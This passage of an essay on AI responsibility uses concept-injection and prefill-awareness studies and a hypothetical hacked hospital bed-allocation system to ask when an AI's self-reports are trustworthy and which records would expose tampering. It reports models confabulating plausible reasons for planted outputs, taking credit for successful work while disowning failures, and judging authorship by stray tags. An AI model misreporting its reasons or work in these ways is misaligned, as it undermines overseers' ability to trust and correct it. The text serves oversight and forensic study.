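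Lindsey then repeated the test while changing the model's internal activity. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activity just before the model began to talk about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey added this pattern while the model was reading the sentence, before it reached the planted reply. This made the model less likely to call the word an accident. In the "bread" example, it said that it had meant the word and invented a reason, then noticed that the reason was bizarre and withdrew the claim. In another example, the invented reason was plausible, and the model stuck to it.

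Lindsey ran the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern after the planted reply, while the model was reading the question about that reply, didn't have a similar effect. This suggests that the model was checking the word against its own state from before the word appeared, not just rereading the conversation.

That is a sensible way to recognise one's own acts, but it can fail if someone alters the earlier state. If an intruder only forged an order in the hospital system's name, the system might notice that it had been favouring Ruth and deny that the order was its own. If the intruder also altered its internal state to favour Omar, the system might accept the order as its own and give a medical reason for it. Its sincere claim that it meant to choose Omar would then be very weak evidence, and the tampering may fully excuse it.

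Lindsey had supplied the word "bread" in the experiment, so the added pattern didn't cause the model to say it, whereas in a real override the altered state would cause the order. The system would then be right that the order matched its intention, and wrong only in thinking that the intention came from its own deliberation.

In another experiment, Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activity and asked whether they detected one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and it never claimed to detect one in 100 trials without an injection. Suppose the hospital's system were equally good at detecting interference, and an investigator thought there was a 50% chance of tampering. The investigator could be nearly certain of tampering if the system reported it, but if the system reported nothing, the probability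 would fall only to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1), or about 44%.

A system that didn't expect interference would probably notice it less often. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

### Replications and criticism

Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), again found that models could detect injected concepts at a moderate rate without false alarms, across a variety of prompts. Lindsey was one of the researchers, but others have replicated the basic result in models that anyone can download. The paper also discusses a worry called causal bypassing, which is that the injection might cause a correct report by a route that doesn't pass through the state the model is reporting, as if a drug made people dizzy and separately made them say "I'm dizzy".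 The researchers who formalised this worry think the detection test is the strongest evidence against it, because a pattern for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of receiving an injection.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a different objection, that a model could pass Lindsey's test just by noticing that something was odd. They added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but they didn't directly alter its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had detected injections in the original test, often reported an injected thought here too. Even when given the option to answer that someone had manipulated the text, they failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude model that Lindsey used, and they don't conclude that models can't introspect.

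A general sense of what fits might also explain the "bread" result, since a planted word fits better once the model's activity contains the matching pattern. A system that could detect only that something was odd could still raise an alarm. But its report wouldn't show investigators whether the intruder had planted a sentence in a letter or altered the system's processing, and the two kinds of tampering can provide different excuses for what the system did.

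*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise text that someone has inserted into their side of a conversation. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions that went against its preferences, depending on the kind of insertion, and never disowned its own text. More revealing prompts raised its detection rate to 95% for one kind of insertion. But when simply asked to continue a conversation, models almost never mentioned that anything was wrong.

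On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and a Gemini model were also more likely to say that work was theirs if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successes. Opus 4.5 sometimes judged whether work was its own by hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by mistake. If the hospital's system said "That wasn't me" after a patient died, an investigator would need to know whether it said the same about patients who recovered.

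### People also get their reasons wrong

People don't always report their own reasons accurately either. Psychologists call it confabulation when someone sincerely gives an explanation they have made up. Singh and colleagues cite a 1977 paper on this by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of its studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they talked about its quality, and none mentioned its position.

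The shoppers' mistake about their reasons doesn't show that they lacked control over what they chose. If the pair on the right had had a hole in it, most of them would presumably have chosen another, so their way of choosing responded to reasons even though they described it wrongly. The hospital system's guidance control likewise doesn't depend on what it says about itself, and researchers can test that control by editing the files. An unfaithful explanation may hide a lack of control, for example if the order of the files actually decides who gets a bed. In that case the system lacks control because of how it decides, and it would still lack control if its explanation were accurate.

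The "bread" experiment is a bigger problem for the requirement that the process be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza hold that an agent's view of itself as the source of its behaviour must rest on evidence, and a system that accepts any order as its own if it matches its present state has fairly weak evidence. But that evidence might be good enough when nobody is interfering, since people don't lose ownership of their decisions just because a neurosurgeon could fool them.

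Wrong beliefs about one's own reasons can affect whether one meets the epistemic condition. If the system doesn't realise that Ruth's criminal record lowers her priority, it may have the same excuse for discriminating as Herbert, the manager who didn't know why the hiring system had rejected April. The excuse is weaker if the system had already received an audit warning about this tendency and did nothing to check.

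It can be fair to hold someone answerable for a decision even if the reasons they give turn out to be wrong. A teacher who punishes a pupil out of dislike, but sincerely believes it was for talking, still has to answer to the pupil's parents. They can point out that she let other talkative pupils off, and she can admit it and treat the pupil better. Asking for her reasons would make much less sense if her explanations had no connection with her decisions, so that she agreed with every criticism and carried on as before.

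Researchers could check for such a connection in the hospital's system by showing it that the order of the files had changed 40 of 100 test decisions, then testing it on 100 new pairs of patients. If the order now changed only 5 decisions, the criticism would have affected how the system decides. If the system stopped mentioning the order but the order still changed 40 decisions, only its explanations would have changed. A system could therefore be answerable even if it describes its reasons inaccurately, but probably not if what it says is permanently disconnected from how it decides.

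### Records that would reveal a hack

The system's own account may be wrong, so investigators need other evidence to tell the original bed case from the five hacked ones. Ruth gets the bed in the original case, and Omar gets it in the hacked ones. An untouched copy of the system, given the files from the original case, should usually choose Ruth too.

| What the intruder did | What the system might say | Most useful record |
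|---|---|---|
| Forged the order | It never chose Omar | A log of every decision the system made |
| Falsified the files | Omar needed the bed more | Earlier copies of the files and the readings from bedside monitors |
| Planted instructions | It followed the director's note, or a medical reason | The complete text that the system read |
| Altered its processing | An invented medical reason | Saved internal activity from that night |
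| Retrained its values | Ruth's criminal record counted against her | A copy of the approved version of the system |

A faithful trace can show which reasons produced a decision without showing how the system came to have them. The retrained system's trace might accurately give its real reason for choosing Omar, but it wouldn't show that the system had had that reason for only a day. To find that out, investigators would have to compare the system's settings with the approved version.

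Altered processing is the hardest hack to detect, because the files and the system's settings may look normal afterwards. If nobody saved the internal activity, investigators could run a clean copy on the same files. Suppose the copy chose Omar in only 3 of 100 runs, and the suspected tampering would have made the system choose him every time. An investigator who began with a 50% suspicion of tampering should raise it to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.03), or about 97%. This is much stronger evidence than the system's failure to report anything. It still isn't proof, because a system that chooses its words partly at random will sometimes make an unlikely choice without tampering. A record of the random numbers it used that night would let investigators repeat the decision exactly, if the hospital's computers could reproduce the rest of the calculation.

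If the hospital saved the internal activity, researchers could look for a pattern favouring Omar that nothing in the files explains. They could then remove the pattern and see whether the decision changed, which would be better evidence of what caused it than finding the pattern alone. Lindsey warns, however, that a pattern may represent other things in the model besides what researchers intend.

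The hospital might not be able to get all these records. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed companies' documentation in May, found that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning rather than the raw traces. Anthropic could return traces, but some of its models left them out by default. A hospital that buys its system from such a company may have to ask the company to investigate, even though the company could be partly to blame. The records also need protection from the intruder, so the hospital should keep copies on a separate computer, where neither the system nor its maintenance account can change them.

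Even perfect records wouldn't settle every case. Frankfurt and Mele could agree on when the intruder retrained the system, which values changed and how the system reached its decision, and still disagree about whether it had an excuse.
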